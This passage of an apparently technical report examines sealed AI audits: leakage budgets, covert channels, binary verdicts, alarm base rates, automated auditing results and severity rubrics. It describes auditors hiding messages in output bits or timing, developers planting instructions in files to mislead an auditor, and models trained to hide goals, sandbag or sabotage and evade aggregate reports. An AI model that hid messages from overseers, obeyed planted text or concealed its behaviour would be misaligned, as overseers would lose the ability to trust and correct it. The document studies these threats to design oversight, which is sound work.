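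A release's arrival time can carry more information than its contents. An overseer that can record the arrival to the nearest second within an hour can distinguish 3,600 possible times, or 11.8 bits, even if the release is a single yes. A timestamp written into the release can hold even more, about 32 bits over the same hour if it runs to microseconds, and nobody can check whether its last few digits are genuine. The monitoring devices in Cankaya's design therefore send no timestamps, and each side records when a message arrives.

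Rowstron suggests that the auditor could always take the same time to answer, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this into the prototype. A fixed delay would make audits much slower. When the prototype examined its own code, it took a little over a minute per question on the harder tasks, so 40 questions would take about 50 minutes. With a 20-minute delay, they would take more than 13 hours. The parties could save most of that time by agreeing on all the questions first and releasing the answers together at a set hour, but they could not then ask follow-up questions.

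### Whether a few bits matter

Rowstron and Cankaya disagree about how much leakage is safe because they expect different opponents. Rowstron treats 80 bits per session as safe, while Cankaya writes that "even single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential".

In Rowstron's system, both sides trust the auditor, and its code is published for inspection. The threat to the developer's secrets comes from the questions, and the secrets the paper mentions in discussing that threat are large, such as weights and keys. Against that threat, 80 bits is a strong limit for one session.

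Cankaya is designing for a treaty between rival states. In the worst case, the overseer is a government working with all its domestic companies to steal the developer's weights, code and training data. Some of the computers that examine the evidence are programmable machines that the overseer controls, and they handle the secrets directly. Such a machine could search everything it handles, pick out the most valuable fact and encode it in whatever bits were available. The overseer's companies would compete with the developer, so they could immediately use even a single leaked design choice.

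In the same paper, Cankaya is much less strict about hidden channels from the developer's main servers. The concern there is that the developer secretly runs forbidden work and smuggles out the results, which usually takes a lot of data. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such channels below kilobits per second and does not insist on zero.

*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes fixed-source systems, which a small, fixed amount of leaked information can compromise, from continuous-source systems, which are in danger only from a leak at a high, sustained rate. A channel of one bit per second would carry a 256-bit key in just over four minutes, but would need about 250,000 years to carry a trillion weights. Long before AI audits, Moskowitz and Kang argued in *Covert Channels* that a channel's capacity was not enough to judge its danger,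 and proposed also using a "small message criterion".

A limit like Rowstron's is therefore reasonable for a domestic regulator that asks approved questions, provided both sides have good reason to trust the auditor. That trust is harder to establish for a model than for ordinary code. Reading the program around the model would not show whether someone had trained the model to hide messages in its answers, and Cankaya lists detecting such backdoors as an open research question. Between rival states, it is safer to assume that the auditor will leak as much information as its output can carry.

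### Setting and tracking a leakage budget

A leakage budget is an agreed limit on the total number of bits that may leave the enclave over a stated period. Nobody has established the right figure, and Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from technical failures and retries would be acceptable. The developer's list of secrets at least shows which figures are too high.

Protecting model weights hardly constrains the budget, but protecting a key does. The simplest protection is to keep keys out of the enclave. If a key has to be inside, a 256-bit key can tolerate a leak of up to 128 bits during its lifetime, because cryptographers generally regard the remaining 128 unknown bits as too many to search. A developer that replaces the key every year can renew the budget just as often. A design choice stays sensitive until rivals discover it, so its budget has no natural renewal date. No useful budget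 is small enough to protect a secret of only a few bits, so the developer has to exclude the questions and fields that touch on such secrets and leave out any files the audit does not need.

Suppose the two sides agree on a limit of 128 bits a year. Four audits with the 20-field form could reveal 240 bits, which exceeds the limit. If they cut the form to eight fields with eight options each, each audit could reveal 24 bits, and four could reveal 96. A monthly check that can return yes, no or error adds 1.6 bits each time, or 19 over the year, which leaves 13 bits. The overseer could use 6.7 of them for a count of breaches rounded to the nearest hundred, but the exact count would need 13.3.

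The parties can often reduce the number of bits a release can reveal by combining results first. If an audit consists of 3,000 random checks, releasing the result of every check can reveal 3,000 bits. Stating only whether any check failed can reveal 1 bit, and identifying the first failure would add about 12 more.

Each release should count against the budget as the most information its format could convey, including through errors and variation in timing, even if its content reveals little. The enclave cannot keep the running total by itself, because it retains nothing between audits. In Rowstron's system, the developer signs a ticket for each session stating the maximum number of questions. Both sides could keep a signed record of these tickets, and a new enclave could be set to start only if the two records match. The record also has to cover every overseer that might share what it learns,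 because three regulators with separate budgets of 128 bits each could pool 384 bits.

A budget that is too small can stop an investigation before it reaches an answer. When Rowstron tested the system on 21 published codebases, the overseer's agent asked between 23 and 54 questions to judge five properties of each, and seven audits took more than 40. A developer with something to hide would benefit if the budget ran out, and might cause errors to use it up. The agreed plan can remove that incentive by requiring the developer to grant extra bits whenever its own files or machines cause errors.

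## Binary verdicts

A binary verdict can reveal less than any other format, and an official can understand it without technical help. Because the answer is only yes or no, the question must specify anything in particular that the overseer wants to learn.

### Wording the question

In the invented case of the grading script, the overseer might first ask whether the developer trained its model responsibly. The two sides could disagree about what "responsibly" means, and the auditor would have to choose a meaning for them. A better question specifies which records to check, what conduct to look for and what evidence counts, such as "Among 10,000 episodes drawn at random from the committed logs of this run, did the reward in any episode depend on the text of the model's private reasoning?"

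If the question is whether any episode was faulty, one faulty episode and 412 both produce a yes, and in a large run a stray software error could be enough. If the overseer would act only on a breach rate above 1%, the question should be whether the rate exceeds 1%.

A sample cannot settle close cases, though. When the true rate is exactly 1%, a sample of 10,000 contains more than 100 breaches about half the time, so the verdict is nearly random. The parties could agree that the auditor answers yes above 120 breaches, no below 80, and "unsure" in between. A developer with a true rate of exactly 1% would then get "unsure" about 96% of the time, and a developer below 1% would wrongly get a yes at most about 2% of the time.

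"Unsure" also lets the auditor avoid guessing when the logs are incomplete. "Error" covers failures of the audit itself, such as a file that does not match its hash. The auditor may also decline the job. When Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested recent models as auditors of other agents' logs, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the logs. The parties need to decide in advance what happens after each of these answers. If "unsure" ends the inquiry, a developer with something to hide has a reason to keep unclear records.

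### How Agentic Witnessing produces a verdict

Rowstron built Agentic Witnessing around binary answers. The signed ticket that opens a session limits the overseer's questions and caps the auditor's data requests per question, for example at 50. The developer's program holds the files and gives the auditor a list of their hashes.

The overseer's program is an AI agent that breaks a broad task, such as finding out whether some code implements the system described in a paper, into small true-or-false questions. To answer each question, the auditor can list, read or search the files. A filter written in ordinary code then lets through only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so the overseer's program never receives an explanation.

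Meanwhile, the auditor and the developer's program each keep a running hash of their exchange:

H₀ = Hash(hash of the file list, ticket)

Hᵢ = Hash(Hᵢ₋₁, request i, reply i)

Altering one request or reply would change every later hash, so the latest hash fixes everything the auditor asked for and saw. When the auditor reaches an answer, the developer signs the latest hash, the answer and the question number, along with a token that identifies the session. The auditor adds the question and signs the result:

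certificate = Sign_auditor(Sign_developer(H, answer, session token, question number), question)

The overseer receives one certificate per question. Because the developer signs first, it could refuse to sign an answer it dislikes. The agreed plan should therefore treat a refusal as a failed audit.

At the end of the session, the auditor writes a full log of the questions, the evidence it read and its reasons for each answer. It encrypts the log so that only the developer can open it, and sends both sides a copy. Rowstron intends the log for disputes, in which the developer could open it to show a court how the auditor reached its conclusion. This favours the developer, which can open the log if a verdict wrongly accuses it but has no motive to do so if a verdict wrongly clears it. In the second case, the overseer would need a legal power to compel disclosure.

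The log could also expose tampering. A developer can plant instructions in its files, such as a comment telling the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that the auditor cannot avoid reading such text, and relies on the record to deter developers from planting it. The developer hashes its files before the audit begins, so any planted text stays in the signed evidence, though someone still has to look for it. Rowstron suggests that the overseer ask the auditor whether the files contain signs of such an attack, but an auditor already fooled by the planted text might answer wrongly.

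### The test on 21 code repositories

The 21 codebases in Rowstron's test accompany published computer science papers, and the system treated the public code as secret. For each codebase, the overseer's program first received the right paper and answered its five questions. Rowstron then repeated the audits with a wrong paper, chosen at random from the others in the set.

| Question | With the right paper | With a wrong paper | Answers that changed |
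|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | 21 no | 20 |
| Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from the code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | 19 |
| Does the code seem complete, would it compile, and is there evidence that someone tested it and it works? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no | 6 |
| Is it production quality or good prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype | 4 |
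| Are all the cryptographic functions correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable | 8 |

The system did well on the first two questions. When it was given the right paper, five of its answers were unexpected, but Rowstron looked into them and thought they were correct. When it was given a wrong paper, it always answered no. The wrong papers were an easy test, since a random paper usually describes a different system. A harder test came up by accident, when an early draft of Rowstron's paper described limits on questions before the code had them. The system reported that the code only partially implemented the paper.

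The other three questions do not mention the paper, so a wrong paper should not have affected the answers. Yet 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron describes the 18 as less than 20% of the answers, which is true only if the total includes the 42 answers to the first two questions. Fifteen of the 21 repositories received at least one different answer. On cryptography, five answers changed between yes and no although the code was the same.

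Some of the trouble came from the wording of the questions. The third question asks several things at once. For three repositories, the system found code that looked complete enough to build but no evidence that it worked, and it answered no. The last question assumes that the code contains cryptography. For comparison, Rowstron gave Google's coding tool Gemini CLI full access to the code. Gemini CLI found no cryptography in three repositories where the system had answered no, which implied that the cryptography was faulty.

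Gemini CLI disputed 11 of the 105 results, all on the last three questions. In three of the 11, it agreed with the one-word answer but rejected the reasons for it. For one repository, the system had mistaken a mainly C++ project for a Python one and had missed its tests, but its answer of yes was still correct. Both tools relied on Google's models, so they may miss the same errors. Rowstron also did not check every statement by hand, so the test does not provide an accuracy rate.

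Rowstron warns readers to study the detailed verdict rather than take the final single word as the answer. The overseer's program writes the detailed verdict outside the enclave, using only the short answers it has collected, so it reveals nothing further about the files. For the Sarathi-Serve project, the system found no good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results, but the detailed verdict also included the fact that the paper directs readers to a different branch of the repository. An overseer that saw only the "no" might have suspected fraud, when the auditor had simply received the wrong version of the code.

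The test did not show that the system keeps data confidential. Rowstron emulated the enclave on a processor without the necessary hardware, and a remote model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, did the reasoning. Whatever the auditor passed to the model therefore went to the model's provider. The design also allows for a smaller model inside the enclave, which would keep the data there but reason less well.

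### Pass or fail in warhead inspection

Arms control researchers faced a similar problem decades earlier. An inspector wants to confirm that a container holds a genuine nuclear warhead, but the radiation that identifies the warhead also reveals details of its design. American laboratories therefore built instruments that analyse the radiation internally and show only pass or fail. Two of them, CIVET from Brookhaven National Laboratory and TRIS from Sandia National Laboratories, compared an item's gamma rays with a template recorded from a reference item.

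If the inspected country supplies a fake reference item, matching fakes will pass. A sealed audit has the same weakness if the developer supplies false logs. Both sides must also trust the electronics. According to Cankaya, three decades of research on such electronics for nuclear inspections between rival states succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An AI auditor needs far more complicated hardware.

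The warhead instruments had an advantage over an AI auditor because comparing a measurement with a template is a fixed calculation, which both sides can write down and test on known objects. An AI auditor may need judgement to decide whether a script penalises a model for its reasoning, and that judgement can vary from one run to the next.

### Adding the hashes of suspect data

Cankaya's treaty design allows for something between a bare verdict and a report. The overseer already holds hashes of the developer's records. If a check finds nothing wrong, the release can just list the hashes the check covered. If the check fails, the release could also identify the hashes of the suspect data. The overseer still could not read those records, but it would know which ones to demand and could tell if the developer substituted something else.

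Identifying one record among 10,000 takes up to 13.3 bits. Identifying all 412 faulty episodes in the invented case would take about 2,470 bits, so the parties might allow the auditor to identify only the first one in the sample's order. That rule also stops a dishonest auditor from choosing among the 412 to send a hidden message. The developer should mix a random value into each record before hashing it. Otherwise, the overseer could hash guesses at a short log entry until one matched.

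A pointer is useful because a failed check does not show what went wrong. Cankaya lists deliberate cheating, a random hardware fault and a misjudged borderline case as possible causes. The checks deter nobody if cheats can blame every failure on a malfunction, but an overseer who treats every malfunction as cheating will raise false alarms that destroy the agreement.

### How often an alarm is right

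Suppose an auditor carries out 1,000 checks and 20 of the cases, or 2%, are real breaches. It detects 90% of breaches and raises a false alarm in 5% of clean cases. It will catch 18 breaches and miss two, but it will also raise 49 false alarms among the 980 clean cases. Only 18 of its 67 alarms are right, or 27%. If b is the share of cases in breach, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

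chance that an alarm is right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Passes are wrong much less often, in only two of 933 cases. But 98% of the cases were clean to begin with, so a pass raises confidence that a case is clean only from 98% to 99.8%.

Better detection would do little to make the alarms more reliable. Even if the auditor caught all 20 breaches, only 29% of its alarms would be correct, because clean cases are so common. At 90% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.2% for nine in ten alarms to be correct. Cankaya expects a treaty system to screen millions of workloads a day. At a 5% false-alarm rate, each million would produce nearly 50,000 false alarms.

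Checking every alarm again would help a great deal if the second check's mistakes were independent of the first's. About 16 real breaches and two or three false alarms would remain, so 87% of the remaining alarms would be right. But the same model may well misjudge a suspicious-looking clean case twice, so a person or a different method would make a better second check. In the invented case, the auditor can run a program that recalculates each reward with and without the penalty in the grading script.

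An auditor can estimate the overall breach rate even when most of its individual alarms are wrong, provided it knows its own error rates:

breach rate = (alarm rate − f) / (d − f) = (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%

It could then correctly answer yes to "Is the breach rate above 1%?" But if the actual false-alarm rate were 6%, the same 67 alarms would imply a breach rate of only 0.8%, and the answer would be no.

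### What automated auditors have achieved

How well an automated auditor performs depends heavily on how narrow its task is. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that searched for a hidden goal researchers had trained into a model. It found the goal in 13% of runs, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many runs. Three of four human teams had succeeded in Anthropic's original version of the exercise. A different agent wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had specified, and in 88% of runs it could tell models with the behaviour from models without it. A yes-or-no question also specifies what to look for, so it suits an automated auditor better than an open search.

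In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set up a larger search with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. Their auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. It could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be correct, so a successful run could include nine false accusations. Some tools also misled the auditor. One technique, meant to make models more honest, sometimes produced false signs of misconduct.

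How researchers plant a behaviour affects these scores. The best tool found 87% of the behaviours in one group of models that had learned them from written descriptions, but helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a later study using the same models, improved results for those trained on descriptions and barely changed them for those trained on conversations. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, adds that the scores could be too low because Haiku 4.5 is a weak auditor. They could also be too high, since planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones.

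Regulators also need the false-alarm rate, which these searches did not measure. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Its agent examined models that customers had adapted with extra training, and looked for attempts to remove the safeguards. The agent could read the training data and question the model from before and after that training, which is close to what a sealed audit allows. It gave each case a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers set a threshold to turn the score into a verdict. The agent caught 56.2% of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate and 60.1% at 5%.

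The 1% false-alarm rate is based on little evidence, a single false alarm in 100 audits of five harmless models. A threshold strict enough to remove that alarm cut the detection rate to 6.2%. Some of the alarms also had a real basis, since harmless training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Showing that the false-alarm rate is as low as 0.2% would take about 1,500 audits of clean cases with no false alarms.

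The most recent figures, from October 2026, are better. Hall and Thompson gave several models, including GPT-6 Astra, agent logs that human reviewers had already labelled. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score. They caught about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Applying these results to 1,000 checks with 20 real breaches gives:

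| Auditor | Breaches caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example: 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Customer training, strict threshold: 56.2% and 1% | 11 | 10 | 53% |
| Customer training, looser threshold: 60.1% and 5% | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| Sandbagging in agent logs: about 80% and 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |

A verdict can therefore be much more useful if the auditor misses a few more breaches but raises far fewer false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but unsuitable where an overseer must catch nearly every case.

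An auditor can also find the evidence but fail to reflect it in its verdict. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts and summarised them. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly.

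A sealed audit that released only a verdict based on those overall results would have cleared two saboteurs, and nobody outside could have read the transcripts to catch the mistake. The agreed plan could reduce this risk by basing the verdict on the worst confirmed transcript instead of the average.

### Which decisions a verdict can support

A yes that is right only a quarter of the time can still justify asking a developer for information, because an innocent developer loses only the time it takes to reply. Binary verdicts also suit routine monitoring, in which the auditor asks the same narrow question every month and a change in the answer leads to a closer look.

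A verdict of "no" can clear a model on one precise question, especially if a program can check the answer, but it is weak evidence that the model is safe in general. With the strict threshold that Egler and colleagues used, a "no" would lower the chance of a breach only from 2% to 0.9%.

A bare yes is too little to justify a fine or an order to withdraw a model, because it gives no scale, dates or evidence of fault. In the invented case, the developer also could not rebut the verdict without knowing which episode the auditor meant. A signed certificate doesn't supply the missing information. It proves only that the agreed auditor gave that answer after reading those files, and the answer may still be wrong.

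## Severity scores

Severity scores let an overseer rank findings, so if it receives 67 alarms and has staff to follow up ten, it can pick the ten worst. The overseer can also set a threshold for action, such as opening an investigation at 4 out of 5, and see whether a developer's scores rise or fall from one audit to the next.

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives another reason to prefer a scale. A score lets its user set the threshold that the builder would set in a yes-or-no monitor. A regulator could therefore change its threshold without anyone having to change and re-examine the code in the enclave.

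### Building a rubric

A rubric is a written guide for turning evidence into a score. It first lists the dimensions, which are the separate things to rate. For a breach by an AI developer, these could be the potential harm, its likelihood, the extent of the breach, the intent behind it, and how hard it is to reverse.

Each level of each dimension needs an anchor, a description of what qualifies for that level. For extent, level 3 might mean that between 1% and 10% of training episodes broke the rule. Without anchors, two scorers can agree on every fact and still choose different numbers. The rubric also needs a method for combining the levels into one score, unless the parties prefer to keep them separate.

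### The CVSS formula

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the software industry's standard for rating security flaws from 0 to 10. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) describes the eight ratings behind a base score in version 3.1. Four cover how easily someone could attack: how far away the attacker can be, what conditions the attack requires, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether another user has to do something first, such as open a file. Three cover damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component.

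Each rating has a fixed numerical value. If the damage does not spread, the formula is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

ease of attack = 8.22 × V × X × P × U

score = impact + ease of attack, up to a maximum of 10

The scorer rounds the result up to one decimal place, and a flaw with no impact scores 0. For example, an attacker using Dirty Pipe, a Linux flaw from 2022, needs an ordinary account on the machine (V = 0.55, P = 0.62) but no special conditions (X = 0.77) or help from another user (U = 0.85). All three kinds of damage are high, at 0.56 each. The impact is 5.87 and the ease of attack is 1.83, which gives a score of 7.8. In CVSS, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", between "medium" and "critical".

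The formula gives less weight to each additional kind of damage. High damage of one kind adds 3.6 points, of two kinds 5.2, and of three kinds 5.9. Wunder and colleagues cite critics who say that nobody has justified the formula with theory or evidence. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, warns that the score measures severity and not risk. The basic score ignores intent and the chance that anyone will attack, so an AI regulator could not adopt it unchanged.

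CVSS has one feature worth copying. Scorers publish their eight ratings in a short code beside the score, so anyone can recalculate the score and see which rating they dispute.

### Petri's separate scores

Petri is an open-source tool for testing how AI models behave. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and later gave it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral. The handover coincided with the release of version 3.0 in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

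In Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an auditor model turns a short instruction into a realistic situation and talks to the target, the model under test. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, such as whether the target flattered the user or did something dangerous.

Petri has no formula for an overall score. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to look first at the dimensions that rate the audit itself. If the auditor failed to create a coherent situation, or the target realised it was being tested, the other scores may mean little. A sealed audit could apply the same check and release "unsure" instead of a score when the audit went badly.

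For each score above 1, the judge explains its reasoning and cites specific messages. In a sealed audit, those messages would normally stay inside the enclave, so the overseer would lose the easiest way to check a surprising score.

Petri's scores are better for comparing models than for setting a legal limit. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each model through 181 situations with two auditors and three judges, which produced 1,086 scores per model on each dimension. Anthropic warns that the averages depend on how many of the situations could provoke the behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary. If a model scores 9 in ten situations and 1 in ninety others, its average is 1.8. Adding a hundred harmless situations in which it scores 1 lowers the average to 1.4, although the model has not changed.

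### How well human scorers agree

Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each. The users split about 60 to 40 on scope, whichever flaw they were rating. Years of experience made no measurable difference, but people who consulted the official guidance while scoring did better. About 30% of participants had never read it. One participant admitted choosing a rating arbitrarily to get the low score that seemed right.

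Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of these participants changed at least one severity level. Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Almost as many ratings fell as rose, so the participants had not simply become stricter.

Organisations also disagree about severity scores. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, examined 43,997 flaws that both the US National Vulnerability Database and another organisation had scored. The two scores differed in 61% of cases. Sometimes one side had information that the other lacked. In other cases, a flaw allowed several attacks, and one organisation scored the most damaging attack while others blended them.

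Agreement has improved since 2025, apparently because organisations now write fuller descriptions. Before then, 48% of the organisations typically differed from the database on at least one rating, compared with 16% afterwards. Both figures count a flaw as agreed if the database published no score of its own, so they probably understate disagreement.

Broad severity bands can hide disagreements that do not matter. For runC Overwriting, a flaw in software that isolates programs from each other, Zhang and colleagues list ratings from four organisations and from two analysts who had carried out the attack. The ratings differ on the conditions and privileges an attacker needs, and their scores range from 7.5 to 8.6, but all fall in the "high" band.

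The choice of scoring system can matter more than who does the scoring. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other systems on 600 Microsoft flaws and found that the four systems disagreed about which flaws were most urgent.

### How well AI judges agree

Apollo Research tested 16 AI models as judges on 2,904 records of coding agents at work. Its researchers had planted failures in the records, such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions, and each judge rated the severity from 1 to 10. The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

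The reference scores came from a longer process that also used AI models, which had access to what the researchers had planted. The researchers checked 100 of these scores by hand and agreed with 99. The evidence that the judges' scores match people's is therefore indirect. A RAND report warns that AI grades can differ from expert judgement, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields.

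A judge can also rank cases well but put them on the wrong side of a threshold. If it scored every case two points too low, its ranking would be perfect, but it would miss many cases above the threshold. In one of Apollo Research's examples, an agent that had only been told to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production process and changed live data. The reference score was 8, while GPT-5.5 gave the case 7, Opus 4.8 gave it 5, and Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2. With a threshold of 7, only GPT-5.5 of these three judges would have flagged the case for investigation.

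Running the same judge again does little to fix this, because repetition removes random variation but not a consistent bias. *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, the documentation for SimpleAudit, reports that the tool's scores settle to within about 1 point out of 100 after ten runs, but these repeatable scores could still be wrong. Apollo Research got better results by averaging judges from different companies. The best pair, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, differed from the reference score by 0.85 points on average. The scores from Apollo's two strongest Claude judges were closer to each other than either was to the reference, so agreement between similar models is weak evidence that a score is correct.

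### What a signed score proves

Attestable Audits, a system designed by Schnabl and colleagues, publishes each signed score in a public log, along with the hashes of the model, test code and test data. This lets a customer confirm later that an answer came from the model that received the score.

Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on three tests of 500 prompts each. The researchers had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. They compared it with the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU) outside an enclave.

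| Measure | Compressed, in the enclave | Uncompressed, on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |

The enclave probably did not lower the scores, because the compressed model answered 48.6% to 52.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on similar machines without one. Most of the extra cost came from using an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as five times the normal cost.

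As with a signed verdict, the signature proves where the number came from, but not that it is precise or that the test was good. A toxicity rate of 2.4% means 12 toxic replies out of 500, and the true rate could plausibly be between 1.4% and 4.2%. If the legal limit were 3%, the signed score would not show whether the model met it.

The enclave can certify that one model is a compressed copy of another, but the two may behave differently, as the multiple-choice results suggest. The signed statement must also cover the test result. The signature described in the paper's text does, but the simplified code listing signs only the hashes of the model and the test. If someone implemented the listing as written, a cheat could publish a different result beside a valid signature.

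### Learning from small changes

A change in a finely graded score can reveal more than the initial score. If a developer's score moves from 6.8 to 6.9 after the developer adds a new data source, the overseer learns something about that source. If the rubric simply multiplies the breach rate by a published weight, the overseer can calculate the exact rate from an unrounded score.

The developer could also make small changes to its model, request a new score after each one, and keep the changes that improved the score. The model would get better at the hidden test without necessarily getting safer.

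*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that this can work even for someone who knows nothing about the subject. In its example, the test has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. The cheat submits random sets of guesses, keeps those that score above half, and answers each question by majority vote among them. After 400 submissions, the combined answers would score about 57% on the hidden test but only 50% on new questions. Rounding each score to the nearest 1.6 percentage points would not stop the attack.

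Their remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the last released score by more than a set step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. For a failure rate, where lower is better, the rule is:

if new rate < last released rate − step, release the new rate, rounded to the nearest step

otherwise, release the last released rate again

The table applies the rule to seven versions of a model on a hidden test of 1,000 questions. The step is 2 percentage points, and the first version always receives a score.

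| Version | Exact failure rate | Coarse band | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3% | Over 10% | 12% |
| 2 | 11.4% | Over 10% | 12% |
| 3 | 10.1% | Over 10% | 12% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 5% to 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 5% to 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 6.8% | 5% to 10% | 6% |
| 7 | 15.2% | Over 10% | 6% |

If the auditor reported exact rates, the developer would learn the effect of every change. Coarse bands hide most of these effects, but a developer whose rate is close to the 10% line could cross it repeatedly and learn from differences of a single question. Under the Ladder, the line moves after each success. Once version 4 has received a score of 10%, the developer learns nothing more until a version falls below 8%.

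With ordinary scores, the misleading gain can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, but with the Ladder it grows far more slowly, with a power of the logarithm of that number. The loss of detail need not matter much to honest users. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the rule to 1,785 real entries in a prediction contest, the top ten barely changed.

A regulator cannot use the Ladder alone. The rule was designed for contests, in which only the best entry counts, so it still gives 6% for version 7, even though the model has become much worse. A regulator could use the Ladder while a developer is improving its model, then test the final version on fresh questions and release the result once, as a coarse band.

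The Ladder also needs the last released score, but each audit starts in an empty enclave, so the enclave could read that score from a signed public log. A developer could get around the Ladder by submitting versions under several names, because each name would have its own ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. All of a developer's submissions to the same hidden test should therefore share one ladder.

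### One breach under two rubrics

An auditor could reasonably rate the invented case of the grading script, with its 412 breaches in 10,000 sampled episodes, like this:

| Dimension | Anchor that fits | Level, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The model could learn to hide serious misconduct | 4 |
| Likelihood | Plausible, but no sign of it yet | 3 |
| Extent | Between 1% and 10% of episodes | 3 |
| Intent | Careless, with no sign that anyone knew | 2 |
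| Reversibility | The developer would have to retrain the model | 4 |

Under a hypothetical law that lets a regulator order retraining at a severity of 4, the regulator could act only if the second rubric were used. That rubric takes the highest of the five levels, which is 4, while the first averages them to 3.2 and rounds to 3.

Both rules are defensible. Averaging gives the developer credit when a breach is limited and unintended, but it can make an accidental catastrophe look moderate. Taking the highest level prevents that, but it could give a deliberate but harmless breach a score of 5.

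How the rubric measures extent is a less obvious choice, but it can have the same effect. If the sample contained 600 spreadsheet episodes, the script affected 69% of them. A rubric that measured extent only within the affected type of task, and assigned level 5 to anything above half, would raise the average to 3.6. That rounds to 4, so the regulator could order retraining even under the averaging rule.

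To make such a score open to challenge, the parties should publish the anchors, the combining rule, the rounding rule and the threshold before the audit begins, though they can keep the test questions secret. They should also identify the judge model and its instructions, and state how many times it scored the case and how much its scores varied.

The release should include the level for each dimension as well as the total. This raises the maximum information it can reveal from 2.3 bits to 11.6, but lets the developer see what to dispute. For example, the developer might argue that reversibility should be 2 because it can undo the damage by returning to an earlier version of the model. Under the second rubric, that argument alone would not prevent the order, because harm would still be at 4.

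## Structured incident reports

An overseer who receives only a severity score of 4 doesn't know what happened, when, or to which model. A structured incident report has a field for each of these. Most fields accept only answers from a fixed list, so the two sides can still calculate how much a completed form could reveal.

### The fields

A useful report form can be very short. Cankaya describes an inspector built by Hausenloy and Li that uses Anthropic's Claude to read a record of a computer's activity and return a verdict, its confidence, and the signals it relied on. In their demonstration, the inspector used measurements such as power, memory use and temperature to judge whether a machine was training a model or running one, and how large the model was. An overseer that doubts the verdict can use the cited signals to decide where to look.

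*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a longer form. Its software checks an AI agent's output for errors that look plausible, such as an analysis of a supposed crisis based on an error page. Each finding includes a severity, a category, the output concerned, a confidence level, a list of evidence and a message for people to read. New checks start in a trial mode, where their findings appear in a separate part of the daily report and trigger no alerts. A regulator could introduce a new field the same way, receiving it for a few audits before acting on it.

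An audit finding that might lead to an order or a fine needs more information. The form should first identify the rule concerned, because a regulator can act only on a breach of a rule. The auditor picks the rule from those listed in the agreed plan. The model and version field holds the label for the developer's committed weights.

The month of a breach is usually enough to show whether it falls within the five-year limit on European fines. A timestamp that identifies one second in a year could carry about 25 bits, most of them useless to the regulator.

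The next field gives the type of breach. The extent should include the number of cases examined as well as the number in breach, since 400 breaches could be a small share of a sample or all of it. The evidence type shows whether the auditor relied on source code, logs, its own tests or only the developer's statements.
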